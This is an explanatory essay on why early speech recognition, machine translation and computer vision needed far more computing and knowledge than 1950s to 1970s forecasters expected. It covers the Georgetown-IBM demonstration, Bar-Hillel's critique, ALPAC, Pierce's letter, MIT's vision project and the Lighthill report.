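# Why speech recognition and computer vision needed far more computing than early researchers expected

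## What a compute estimate counts and what it leaves out

Speech recognition converts spoken words into text. Computer vision extracts information from images, such as the names of the objects in a photograph. Researchers have worked on both since the 1950s, and early on they began to forecast when a machine would take dictation, translate, or describe what a camera sees. Several of these forecasts were wrong by decades. Others, mostly for closed tasks such as chess or speech under a fixed grammar, came close or allowed for more computing than the task turned out to need. Such forecasts rest on an estimate, written down or not, of how much calculation the task takes.

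People cannot easily judge how much computation seeing and hearing require, because they do both without effort. Experiments with damaged speech give some idea of the work they do not notice. When experimenters cut regular gaps into recorded sentences and fill them with bursts of noise, listeners hear a continuous voice and understand more than they do when the gaps are silent. In one experiment described in *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech*, the gain was 15%. Noise in the gaps does not help with lists of unrelated words, so listeners must be rebuilding the missing sounds from the rest of the sentence. Acoustics Today (2018) describes a speaker saying "His tlan neant tating a did rist". The sentence is very hard to follow in quiet, but with a little background noise, listeners replace each garbled word with a sensible one and arrive at "His plan meant taking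 a big risk". The psychologist George Miller remarked in his textbook *Language and Communication* (1951) that listeners rule out unlikely words so quickly and automatically that it is difficult to imagine how they do it.

### Units and terms

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, counted in computer instructions or arithmetic operations. Until the 1990s, the usual measure of a computer's speed was MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A related unit, MIPSS, measures how many millions of instructions a program needs to process one second of speech. A program that needs 100 MIPSS keeps up with the speaker on a 100-MIPS computer, but takes 100 seconds to process each second of speech on a 1-MIPS computer. For modern systems, the common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second.

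A system that learns from examples requires two compute estimates. Training compute is the calculation done once to build the model, and inference compute is the calculation done each time someone uses it. A forecaster who expects programmers to write all the rules by hand will count only inference.

Context is information from outside a sound or image patch that helps to identify it. It can come from the next consonant or from general knowledge, such as which objects people usually throw. Context is one example of a hidden requirement, meaning something the real task demands but the estimate or demonstration left out. Others are unfamiliar speakers, background noise, training data and the need to answer in real time. A task is compute-dominated if, with known methods, more computing and data improve results more than hand-written knowledge does. A new method can therefore make a task compute-dominated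 even if the task itself hasn't changed.

### Three ways to make the estimate

The most direct way to estimate the computing a program needs is to count its operations on the signal. Suppose a microphone delivers 10,000 measurements a second and a program spends 100 instructions on each. That makes a million instructions per second of speech, or 1 MIPSS. For filtering out hum or computing a spectrum, this count is complete. For recognising words, it covers only the first stage and can be far too low, because the program still has to choose between interpretations. William Woods, who led a speech project at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, described this problem in *Speech Understanding Research*, by Bates, Colarusso and colleagues (1974). His group simulated a recogniser, with people standing in for the unfinished parts. At a reasonable setting, matching words against the sound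 alone produced roughly twenty false matches for every true one. A looser setting found more of the true words but overwhelmed the system with false ones. Woods concluded that there were too many possible interpretations for any program to search them all.

Another way to estimate computing needs is to scale up from a restricted demonstration. If a machine recognises ten words with a certain amount of computing, the estimate for a thousand words is a hundred times as much. This is a poor guide when the larger task needs a different method, as it did in speech recognition. At the start of the 1960s, a machine at Bell Telephone Laboratories recognised the spoken digits of a single speaker with 97% accuracy, and another, by Olson and Belar, managed 98% on ten one-syllable words. In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, the phonetician D. B. Fry explained that one could not even double the vocabulary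 with the same method and keep anything like the same accuracy. In the ten digits, each phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another) occurs in at most three different surroundings, so it sounds much the same every time. A larger vocabulary puts the phoneme next to many different neighbours, which alter its sound. When two Bell researchers tried the digit machine on single phonemes, its accuracy was very much lower. Scaling up by vocabulary also leaves out the work of handling other speakers, since the Bell machine was demonstrated on only one.

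The remaining way is to compare with the brain. The estimator works out how much calculation a piece of nervous tissue performs and predicts when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimates of this kind. He also gave his name to Moravec's paradox, the claim that it is easy to make computers reason like adults but hard to make them perceive and move like small children. A brain comparison has the advantage over counting operations that it includes steps nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only inference, leaving out the evolution and childhood learning that got the brain into that state. It also assumes that programmers will find a method that needs about as little computation as the brain's. The estimate can therefore be too low, but it can also be too high if someone finds a method that needs less computation than the brain's.

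### Three layers of context

The nearest layer of context is the neighbouring sounds or pixels. Miller calculated how much it helps with short words. With 25 consonants and 20 vowels, there are 25 × 20 × 25 = 12,500 possible consonant-vowel-consonant syllables, of which only about 2,000 are English words. A listener who catches the first two sounds of a nonsense syllable but misses the last has a 1 in 25 chance of guessing it. If the listener knows that the syllable is a word, the chance is about 1 in 4. Neighbouring pixels also help with pictures, since a dark disc is easier to identify as a wheel when the pixels above it form a mudguard.

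The current conversation or scene provides wider context. Miller reports a 1900 experiment in which a speaker deliberately left out consonants. When listeners heard one-syllable words in isolation, they supplied the missing consonant 13% of the time if it came at the end and 3.5% if it came at the beginning. When they heard the same damaged words in sentences, they supplied it about three-quarters of the time. Even loosely related words helped, and listeners who had just heard "water, hydrogen" were much more likely to complete "ele-ents" as "elements".

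Listeners also use general knowledge from outside the conversation. Miller's example is "He threw the ... out the window". From English grammar, a listener knows that the missing word is a noun. The listener can then rule out anything a person cannot throw, and expect things people often throw, such as balls and rocks. After that, even the faintest trace of sound is enough to choose among the remaining words. Miller pointed out that this choice can be wrong if the man threw a cow or a smile.

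The layers overlap, as this sentence shows, but a machine has to get each from a different source. Neighbouring sounds are already in the recording. To use the conversation, the machine must remember what came before and work out what it was about. General knowledge is not in the signal, so somebody has to write it down or the machine has to learn it from other material.

### Counting the candidates

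A small calculation shows how much the context can save. Suppose a recogniser has listened to a ten-word sentence and, going by sound alone, has five candidates for each word. The number of possible sentences is

5^10 = 9,765,625.

If context removes three of the five candidates at each position, the number falls to

2^10 = 1,024.

Removing 60% of the candidates for each word removes 99.99% of the sentences. But a program gets the full saving only if it uses context to rule out candidates before combining the words. If it builds all the sentences first and then discards the absurd ones, it has already done most of the computation.

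The number of options open at each step is the branching factor, here five or two. In real speech it varies from word to word, and some words are much likelier than others, so engineers use perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next words. Perplexity depends on the language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) lists typical values. Strings of random digits have a perplexity of 10. A 1,000-word set of spoken queries to a naval database has a perplexity of 1,000 if the recogniser treats every word as equally likely at every point, and about 60 with the tightest grammar in the paper's table. For a ten-word query, the effective number of possible word sequences is more than a trillion times larger at a perplexity of 1,000 than at 60.

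No sensible program lists every possible sentence, whatever the perplexity. Beam search, for example, keeps only the best few partial sentences at each step. With five candidates per word and a beam of 100 partial sentences, the program scores fewer than 5,000 extensions for a ten-word sentence, instead of nearly ten million complete sentences. However, it may discard the right answer at the third word, even if the eighth word would have raised that answer's score enough to keep it.

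Context cuts the search, but the machine has to store, learn and apply it, and how much storage and computation this takes depends on the layer of context. A recogniser at University College London that dealt with 13 English phonemes got 24% of words right from the sound alone. Fry reported that the score rose to 44%, with the same speech and acoustic processing, when its builders added the frequencies with which one phoneme follows another. Thirteen phonemes form only 169 pairs, so this improvement took very little extra storage or computation.

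The same idea is much harder to apply to words. Miller noted that the half-million words of the *Oxford English Dictionary* form 500,000² pairs, or 250 billion. Nobody had counted how often each pair occurs, he wrote, because the job was too big. For three words, there are 500,000 times as many possible sequences. Learning these frequencies is as much of an obstacle as storing them. By the mid-1990s, according to Lippmann, researchers had more than 300 million words of text from which to estimate them, but that is only about one word for every 800 of Miller's possible pairs. Most of the pairs never occur in sensible English, but a machine has to learn which ones.

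### What context is worth to people

The arithmetic assumes that context removes three in five candidates. Psychologists have measured how much context helps human listeners, usually by adding noise until the listeners begin to make mistakes.

In the classic experiment, from 1951, Miller, Heise and Lichten kept the listeners, equipment and frequency range the same and varied only the material: digits, sentences scored on their main words, or nonsense syllables. To get half the items right, listeners needed the nonsense syllables to be 17 decibels more intense than the digits, which is about fifty times the power. In another test, listeners knew in advance that each word would come from a list of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 256 words, and they needed louder speech when the list was longer. According to Miller, accuracy depended on "what words might have been spoken" as well as on the sound that reached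 the ear. The experimenters also took the main words out of their sentences and played them in random order, which made them much harder to hear. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, put that difference at up to 30 percentage points.

Boothroyd and Nittrouer then tested the effects of grammar and meaning separately. They played four-word strings in noise to 40 students. Some strings were random ("girls white car blink"), some were grammatical but odd ("ducks eat old tape"), and some were ordinary sentences ("most birds can fly"). The eight students tested with the noise 6 decibels above the speech scored as follows.

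| Material | Words right | Whole strings right |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 35% | 2% |
| Grammar only | 47% | 11% |
| Grammar and meaning | 70% | 46% |

They also found a simple rule that held across noise levels. If *p* is the chance of recognising a word without context, the chance with context is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The value of *k* was about 1.4 for grammar alone and about 2.7 for grammar and meaning together. It can be read as a multiplier on the evidence, so a sensible sentence helps as much as having 2.7 independent channels of sound instead of one. For the 35% in the table, the rule gives 69%, very close to the measured 70%. A much later experiment, *Background noise inhibits listeners' use of contextual cues for dysarthric speech*, found an effect of similar size. Listeners in noise did 26 points better on the last word of a predictable sentence than on the last word of an unpredictable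 one.

All of this material is carefully spoken. In *The Intelligibility of Excerpts from Conversation* (1963), Pollack and Pickett instead cut words out of recordings of ordinary conversation and played them to listeners. In related experiments of 1963 and 1964, they played longer and longer pieces of an utterance. Bard, Shillcock and Altmann (1988), in *The recognition of words after their acoustic offsets in spontaneous speech*, summarise their finding that words in every position became easier to recognise as the piece grew, including words at the beginning that listeners had already heard and missed.

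Bard and colleagues measured how often listeners need later words to recognise an earlier one. They took 288 utterances at random from the conversation of 24 people and played each to 12 listeners, adding one word at a time. Listeners recognised 69% of words as soon as they had heard them. They recognised another 19% only after hearing later words, on average between one and two more, and missed the rest. The researchers excluded utterances with background noise, so noise was not the cause. A speech recognition program therefore has to keep several possibilities for a word until it can use later words to choose between them, which requires more memory and more search.

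In *On the automatic recognition of continuous speech*, Klatt and Stevens (1973) tried to identify 19 unknown sentences by five speakers without listening to the recordings. They worked from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Their first transcription, made from the spectrograms alone, omitted 10% of the speech sounds, and by Woods's account its total error rate was about 25%. When they could also use the vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and a computer to search the word list, they identified 96% of the words. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since one is for sounds and the other for words, but the spectrograms were the same both times. Woods studied the records of the sessions and concluded that the two men had used at least six abilities: finding features in the sound, retrieving possible words, checking a word against the signal,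 judging grammar, judging meaning, and judging what this speaker was likely to say in this situation. They also needed some way to decide which ability to use when. A compute estimate based on the signal covers finding features and perhaps checking words against the signal.

For vision, Irving Biederman ran a comparable test in *Perceiving Real-World Scenes* (1972). He briefly showed viewers photographs of scenes, some intact and some jumbled, and asked them to identify one object at a marked place. They did worse with the jumbled scenes, even when they knew where to look and what to look for. Researchers dispute whether the scene helps viewers see the object or only guess it. Hollingworth and Henderson, in *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?* (1998), repeated one of Biederman's later experiments and found that a fitting scene gave no advantage once they controlled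 for viewers' readiness to report objects that belong there. Using the scene would raise a machine's score either way, but a machine that guesses from the scene will fail on an object that is out of place.

Lippmann collected evidence that people can recognize speech accurately without context, so context may not account for most of what the early estimates lacked. In the 1920s, trained listeners at Bell Laboratories correctly identified 98% of random nonsense syllables in a quiet setting, with no sentence or vocabulary to help them. Context matters most when the sound is poor or the speech careless, and even in casual speech it can add little. In one experiment in *Native Listeners' Use of Information in Parsing Ambiguous Casual Speech*, listeners correctly identified a slurred "is" or "was" 83% of the time in isolation and 88% of the time when they heard the whole utterance.

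The gap Lippmann found between people and machines is even harder to explain by context. The best recogniser of the mid-1990s got 0.72% of spoken digit strings wrong, eighty times the human error rate of 0.009%. A random string of digits contains almost no context, and both the listeners and the recogniser had only ten words to choose from. The listeners were better at telling the sounds apart, across hundreds of different voices.

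## Early forecasts for translation, speech and vision, 1950 to 1973

Between 1954 and 1966, researchers forecast that machine translation and a recogniser for 2,000 spoken words would each be achieved within five years, and that a program would be able to name tools and cups by the end of a summer. All three were wrong by a wide margin. Each was based on a demonstration, or a plan for one, that used material its builders had chosen.

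### Translation: 250 words and six rules

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and reporters. IBM supplied the machine, its new 701, and the programming, while linguists at Georgetown University supplied the dictionary and the rules. Their leader, Leon Dostert, had gone to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic, and came away believing that a small experiment would achieve more than further theory. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that probably no other event has given the field such wide or influential publicity.

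The dictionary contained 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Six rules dealt with word order, the choice between meanings, and words that the program had to add or leave out. The program applied them using code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. The Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954) gives the example of the Russian word *o*, which can mean "about" or "of" and carried the code 141. On meeting a 141, the program looked back for a word with the code 241, which selected the first meaning, or 242, which selected the second. *Nauka*, "science", carried 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". The program therefore used context, but only from the nearest words. Sometimes the word's own ending was enough, as with the stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle".

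The linguists had written the Russian sentences themselves and then worked out which codes would produce the right English. They had also tried the method on officials in Washington who knew no Russian but got the right translations by following the instructions on paper. The demonstration showed that a computer could follow the same instructions, but not whether the method would work on sentences that somebody else had written. About half of the 65 sentences that Hutchins lists are about someone preparing, obtaining or producing a substance, as in "They prepare TNT out of coal".

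Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years", electronic translation might well be working in important fields and several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Each rule would then have had to serve 200 words, compared with about 40 dictionary items in the demonstration, so Dostert was assuming that language becomes more regular as the vocabulary grows. He planned to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, where most words have one usual meaning. The *New York Herald Tribune* went further, promising that the machine would eventually understand "taxied" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman and her plane. Hutchins suspects that this prediction was the reporter's own.

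Six years later there was still no translation centre that used computers for part of the work, and none was planned. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had organised the 1952 conference, blamed this partly on the forecasts. He thought researchers and their sponsors were turning down useful, partly automatic systems because they believed fully automatic translation would arrive soon.

### "The box was in the pen"

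In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a very short story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the story ends with John very happy.

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose, unless the other language happens to have one word for both.
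2. Anyone who knows English well chooses the enclosure, and does so automatically.
3. More text will not help a machine to do the same. Warren Weaver, whose memorandum of 1949 had started much of the research, argued that anyone who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can tell what it means. Bar-Hillel accepted this for intelligent readers. For the sake of argument, he even allowed the machine a program that could take in a whole book.
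4. Readers choose correctly because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. The story does not mention sizes, and no dictionary or translation program of the time contained them.
5. A machine that translates as well as a person therefore needs knowledge of the world, and there is no practical way to supply it.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually objected to the last step and asked why one could not simply give the machine this knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would not be enough, because people know more facts than they could ever store. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences when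 a person would.

He used another pair of sentences to argue against programs that choose a word's meaning from related words nearby. Such a program finds "inkstand" near "pen" and translates "pen" as *plume*, the French word for a writing pen. That is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words in a different order.

The first four steps are hard to fault, but the fifth is weaker. Bar-Hillel inferred that no "imaginable program" could do the job from the fact that nobody had proposed one by 1960. He considered only knowledge that people would write down for the machine, and overlooked the possibility that a program might learn the usual sizes of things from large amounts of text, as language models later did. He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article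 might contain none. His practical conclusion required only that they occur sometimes, because a translation service that promised human quality would then still have to employ an editor. He thought researchers should plan for a partnership between editor and machine.

He also objected to the arithmetic that made translation look nearly solved. By his estimate, a twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible renderings if one takes each word separately. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. The number of renderings falls to

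3^4 = 81.

Bar-Hillel argued that even after a translation program had removed more than 99% of the candidates, the remaining choices would take many times the effort of the earlier ones, and some would stay out of reach. He thought existing methods in fact left at least five or six words in twenty unsettled. A count of candidates shows how much searching a program has avoided, but it is a poor measure of how hard the rest will be to settle, because each may depend on a different fact about the world.

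Bar-Hillel (1962) then forecast that fully autonomous translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, whatever the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics. Oettinger (1963), who led research on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with his critique. Bar-Hillel's forecast was far more accurate than Dostert's for the next few decades, although "never" was too strong.

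### The ALPAC report

By 1964, the American agencies funding this research wanted to know what it was producing. They had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce, an engineer and research director at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee compared machine and human translation as services the government could buy. It found that machines were slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive, and it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

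The committee printed some of the sentences from 1954 alongside machine translations of ordinary scientific Russian from the 1960s. The older samples were more readable because the original sentences had been written for the program, not because the later programs were worse.

The ALPAC report also gave evidence against Bar-Hillel's partnership of editor and machine. In 1962 the Georgetown project needed people to correct its output to make the translations usable, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. An editor who has to check every word against the Russian saves little by starting from a draft. ALPAC recommended spending on linguistics research and practical aids for translators, and American funding for machine translation fell sharply.

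None of the committee's main findings concerned the speed of computers. A faster computer would have produced the same drafts sooner, but the editors would have had just as much to correct.

### Speech: ten digits and one voice

In 1952, K. H. Davis, R. Biddulph and S. Balashek described an electronic circuit at Bell Telephone Laboratories built only to recognise spoken digits. The sound energy of a spoken vowel is concentrated in a few frequency bands called formants, which move as the mouth changes shape. The circuit tracked the two lowest formants through each word. Each digit from "oh" to "nine" traces a different path, so the circuit compared the measured path with ten stored patterns and chose the best match.

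Lindgren's *Machine recognition of human language*, a 1965 survey for engineers, reports that an early speech recognizer was 97 to 99% accurate for a speaker to whom the engineers had adjusted the circuit, but 50 to 60% accurate for other speakers. With a later version, from 1958, other speakers of the same sex could reach 90% by changing their voices to suit the machine.

This drop occurred because voices differ. Context cannot explain it, since the machine had the same ten words to choose from whoever was speaking, and a listener needs no knowledge of the world to recognise a "seven". Lindgren reports measurements from 33 men and 28 women, including the following ranges in cycles per second.

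| Vowel | First formant | Second formant |
|---|---|---|
| as in "feet" | 190 to 406 | 2,000 to 3,100 |
| as in "fit" | 206 to 534 | 1,710 to 2,700 |

Different speakers' vowel ranges overlap so much that one person's "feet" can resemble another person's "fit". A machine therefore can't use patterns stored from one speaker to recognize a new speaker's vowels unless it first works out how those vowels relate to one another.

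According to Lindgren, most researchers from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s believed that recognition would quickly follow once they could break speech into its basic parts. They thought larger vocabularies would need only a larger machine. Further research showed that this view was far too simple. Machines could identify single sounds that selected speakers pronounced carefully, but the same sounds varied too much in continuous speech by many people.

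The forecasts nevertheless became bolder. J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, thought that people would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words to work with a computer by voice. He reported that nobody could yet build such a recogniser, but that several organisations would "happily undertake" to develop one in five years if they could insist on clear speech in the style of dictation, without unusual accents. The forecast failed even though these conditions removed much of the variety that had defeated the digit machine. *Speech recognition has come a long way in 50 years*, in Science News, reprints part of a March 1967 news report on a promising new device that recognised the words "one" to "nine". In 1969, nine years after Licklider's paper, a program by Raj Reddy could recognise 100 words, a twentieth of Licklider's vocabulary, in real time with 95% accuracy.

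Lindgren was more cautious, writing in 1965 that no machine could deal with continuous speech and that none was likely to before the end of the decade. The engineers he interviewed had begun to agree with Fry that a recogniser needs information about the language as well as the sound, but some said they did not know where to begin. Some thought collecting the statistics would involve "a tremendous amount of dog work", and one said the field needed a good idea. James Flanagan of Bell Laboratories told Lindgren that his group was not working on a recogniser.

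### Pierce's letter and the replies

In October 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, he wrote that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition is "severely limited". He quoted the psychologist William James, who had written that much of what people think they hear comes from memory.

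Pierce argued that people recognise speech because they have a general sense of what a conversation is about and can guess what the speaker has said. In one of his examples, summarised by Furui (2015), native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the native speakers' advantage must come from what they already know. Pierce concluded that a machine could not type general speech unless it had an intelligence and a command of the language comparable to a native speaker's. Bar-Hillel had reached much the same conclusion about translation.

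In the rest of the letter, Pierce attacked the people in the field. He wrote that most of them behaved like "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", that they attracted money with glamour and deceit, and that their work had produced no clear or certain knowledge. He complained that they were collecting experiences when they should have been doing experiments.

Artificial intelligence researchers at Stanford, where Reddy had built his program, disagreed with Pierce. They accepted that speakers often leave sounds out and that typing what someone meant can require understanding. But they argued that nobody yet knew how much of spoken English a program could transcribe from sound and grammar alone, and that even an imperfect transcription might be good enough for people to read. Their most important point was that when people talk to a computer about a limited job, the program may know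 as well as any human listener which messages would make sense. They proposed choosing tasks with so little context that they could write it all down, whereas Pierce had treated context as something only a mind could have. They conceded that experimental results in the field were often obscure and that the experimenters were often to blame.

Pierce's train example shows that knowing a language helps a listener in noise, but not that lacking this knowledge was the main fault of the machines of 1969. He estimated that the best of them got about 95% of words right with small vocabularies and few speakers. An error rate of 5% is high when there are so few words to choose from, and knowing the topic of conversation would not have prevented most of the errors. Lippmann's later comparison of listeners and machines on strings of digits supports this view. Pierce was right that general dictation was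 a long way off, but part of the reason was that the machines were poor at recognizing the sounds of speech.

The letter still mattered because of who had written it. Furui recounts that Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, after the engineer Fumitada Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### Vision: the summer of 1966

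In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July 1966, Papert (1966) divided MIT's summer work on computer vision among eleven people he named, with Gerald Sussman as coordinator. He described the aim as "a significant part of a visual system". This plan was less naive than the popular story, in which a professor gives a student the problem of vision to solve as a summer project. One of the eleven, Leslie Lamport, recalls in a note on his *Summer Vision Programs* that he spent the summer programming for the project. Papert had put him in charge of the part that kept track of which areas of the picture the program had already examined.

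The plan was still very ambitious. In July, the group would analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with a single colour or texture on each face and a plain background. In August, the program would move on to similar shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing and coloured bands, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

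The program was to start with the brightness of each point, measured through three colour filters. It would group neighbouring points with similar properties into regions, trace each region's outline, and divide the outline into straight and curved pieces. Then it would compare the pieces with descriptions of known objects. The curved face of a cylinder, for example, has an outline of four pieces: a line, an outward curve, a line parallel to the first, and an inward curve.

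Papert took several things for granted:

- **Surfaces.** He assumed that a surface would appear in the picture as a region with constant properties. July's bricks met this condition because the group would choose them to meet it. The printing on a cigarette packet breaks one face into many regions.
- **Overlap.** The July objects did not overlap, and Papert did not list overlap among the extensions for August. When a cup stands behind a book, part of the outline of its visible region belongs to the book.
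- **Light.** Papert assigned two people to surface properties and listed shading and highlights among the elementary examples. He did not mention shadows.
- **Descriptions.** Someone had to be able to write down what each kind of object looks like. This is easy for a cylinder, but cups and tools come in many shapes. The plan had no provision for learning from example pictures.
- **Separate parts.** Papert chose the task partly because people could work on its pieces independently. Yet he also noted that a program cannot separate objects from their background without considerable analysis of their shapes and surfaces, so the pieces depended on one another.
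- **Computing.** He gave no figure for speed or memory, or for how long the program might take over a picture.

### What the MIT group achieved

*1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which covers work up to February 1970, describes a complete chain of programs that led from a camera picture to the names of objects. One program found lines, another tidied them into a drawing, and a third, by Adolfo Guzman, worked out which regions belonged to the same body, even when one object partly hid another. The last program, by Patrick Winston, recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. It could also learn what an arch is from a few examples and near misses, such as two blocks that support a third but touch each other.

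This was roughly the July goal, with overlapping objects added and balls and cylinders left out, and it had taken more than three years. Researchers came to call such scenes the blocks world. Minsky and Papert wrote that finding the edges was "still a problem" even in these scenes. They showed plots of the light measured across three dull white cubes in front of a dark background. The plots contained true edges, but also a highlight along a corner, the reflection of one cube in the top of another, the boundaries of shadows, and a spot of dirt. If the program missed an inner edge, it might treat two objects as one or split one object into two.

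They called all but a very few earlier attempts at analysing scenes "rather fruitless", and blamed the fixed series of stages that almost everyone had used: clean up the picture, find edges, group them into objects, identify the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next, and the early stages often could not get the answer right, because whether a faint line is an edge depends on the lighting and on what the object is. They wrote that the problem was "too context-dependent" for this approach, and gave the example of a program that analyses a room without knowing what a picture frame is.

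They proposed using knowledge about objects to guide the search for edges. If a block appears to lack an edge, the program can work out where the edge should be and look there, which takes much less computation than searching the whole picture. This kept the number of lines to check in the tens, when a blind search might have had to consider thousands. Context therefore saved computation in vision, as it does in speech when a program rules out words before combining them.

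The method helped with blocks, whose geometry the group could write down. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) set a goal of analyzing a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. They admitted that existing systems worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", with simple objects and few shadows or reflections. More than four years after Papert's memo, the goals for August 1966 had still not been met.

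*Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) considers why people find vision so hard to analyse. People entering a room feel that they see all of it, although at any moment most of it is out of focus and the edges of their visual field have little detail or colour. The report argues that the speed and automatic nature of vision are not enough to explain the difficulty, because people are bad at describing mental processes of any kind and have to develop the concepts for it much as scientists develop a theory. If so, a researcher who plans a vision program by asking what seeing involves will leave out steps without noticing. The report also describes a 1964 program by T. G. Evans that did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on the geometric puzzles in intelligence tests. No program of the time could find a cup on a desk. Moravec's paradox later made this contrast famous.

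### How much computing the forecasters assumed

Like Papert, other forecasters often gave no figure for computing. The few figures from 1954 suggested that existing machines were already more than powerful enough. Hutchins (1994) reproduces a press report in which Cuthbert Hurd, the director of IBM's applied science division, said that the 701 could store roughly a million five-letter words. The largest Webster's dictionary had 600,000 entries. The machine took six or seven seconds to translate a sentence, so a book of 5,000 sentences would have taken about nine hours. Dostert's colleagues, like many others at the time, thought existing computers were "over-engineered" for language because they were designed for numerical calculation. Reporters worried more about the time it took to punch the Russian text onto cards.

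IBM announced that the translation program had needed two and a half times as many instructions as the simulation of a guided missile, but a program's length does not show how much computing it needs, because a short program can run for a year. Hurd's comparison with the dictionary covers only the storage of single words. Storing Miller's 250 billion possible word pairs would have needed a memory hundreds of thousands of times larger, and the pairs would still not have shown whether John's toy box was in a playpen or a writing pen.

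Speech researchers had at first hoped to manage without what Lindgren called "giant computer facilities". Licklider based his forecast on computers, but not on a calculation of how fast they had to be. Two or three years earlier, he wrote, a recogniser for a sizeable vocabulary had seemed ten or fifteen years away, because it would require a better understanding of speech. He gave two reasons for cutting this to five years. Computers would help researchers gain that understanding faster, and sophisticated programs might do well even without much of it. Statistical recognisers later did do well without much of it, but they took decades and far more computing than anyone had in 1960.

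The Stanford researchers who answered Pierce came closest to a numerical forecast. They expected useful results in limited settings, such as giving commands to a computer, given computers ten times as powerful, a few years of improvements to the programs, and a screen that showed users what the machine had recognized. They did not claim that ten times the power would be enough for dictation.

In vision, the cost of computing was already a practical problem. Minsky and Papert noted that the most sensitive ways of detecting edges were "very expensive with conventional hardware", because they had to process so much detail in two dimensions. A rough calculation shows the scale. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points contains a million points. If a program spends 100 instructions on each, a computer that executes 250,000 instructions a second, a reasonable speed for the 1960s, needs

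1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 250,000 = 400 seconds,

or nearly seven minutes for a single operation on a single picture.

With computers a thousand times faster, however, the Georgetown program would have translated its sixty sentences almost instantly, but still with the same six rules. A digit recogniser like Bell's would still have compared a stranger's vowels with the wrong patterns. The MIT group would have gained the most, because it could have run better edge detection, but it would still have lacked an adequate description of a cup. With the methods of the time, missing knowledge and the variety of real voices, texts and objects stopped these projects before a lack of computing did.

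The forecasters underestimated the computing needed too, but this error took longer to discover. They assumed that people would write down the missing knowledge by hand, which uses almost no computer time. The methods that eventually worked extracted it from huge collections of speech, text and pictures, and none of these forecasts included the computing needed for this training.

### The Lighthill report

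The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he divided the research into automation for particular purposes, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted largely of building general-purpose robots. He saw value in the first two but severely criticized the bridge. Researchers had promised far more than they had delivered, and he thought the main general reason for the shortfall was combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program combines more items or looks more steps ahead.

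A program that has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead faces *b*^*d* possibilities. With five options, a computer that is ten times as fast can look only 1.4 steps further in the same time, and one that is a million times as fast gains fewer than nine steps. Knowledge that cuts the options from five to two lets a computer that could look ten steps ahead look 23 steps ahead, with no increase in speed. The less context a program of this kind has for ruling out options, the more computing it therefore needs to look equally far ahead.

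Lighthill's diagnosis fits the robots and puzzle-solving programs he mainly had in mind, which worked in small artificial worlds but became too slow in larger ones. It fits some of the other failures poorly, because the difficulty there was choosing correctly among a few possibilities. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" has only two candidate meanings, and a computer can consider both almost instantly. The Bell recogniser had only ten candidates to choose from, yet it still failed with new speakers.

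John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, debated Lighthill on British television in 1973, alongside Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory, and also published a review of the report. He objected that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the study of problem-solving in its own right, whether by people or machines, which he considered the field's main activity. He added that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had put much of their effort into limiting it. The MIT method of proposing a few likely edges and then checking them is a good example of that effort.

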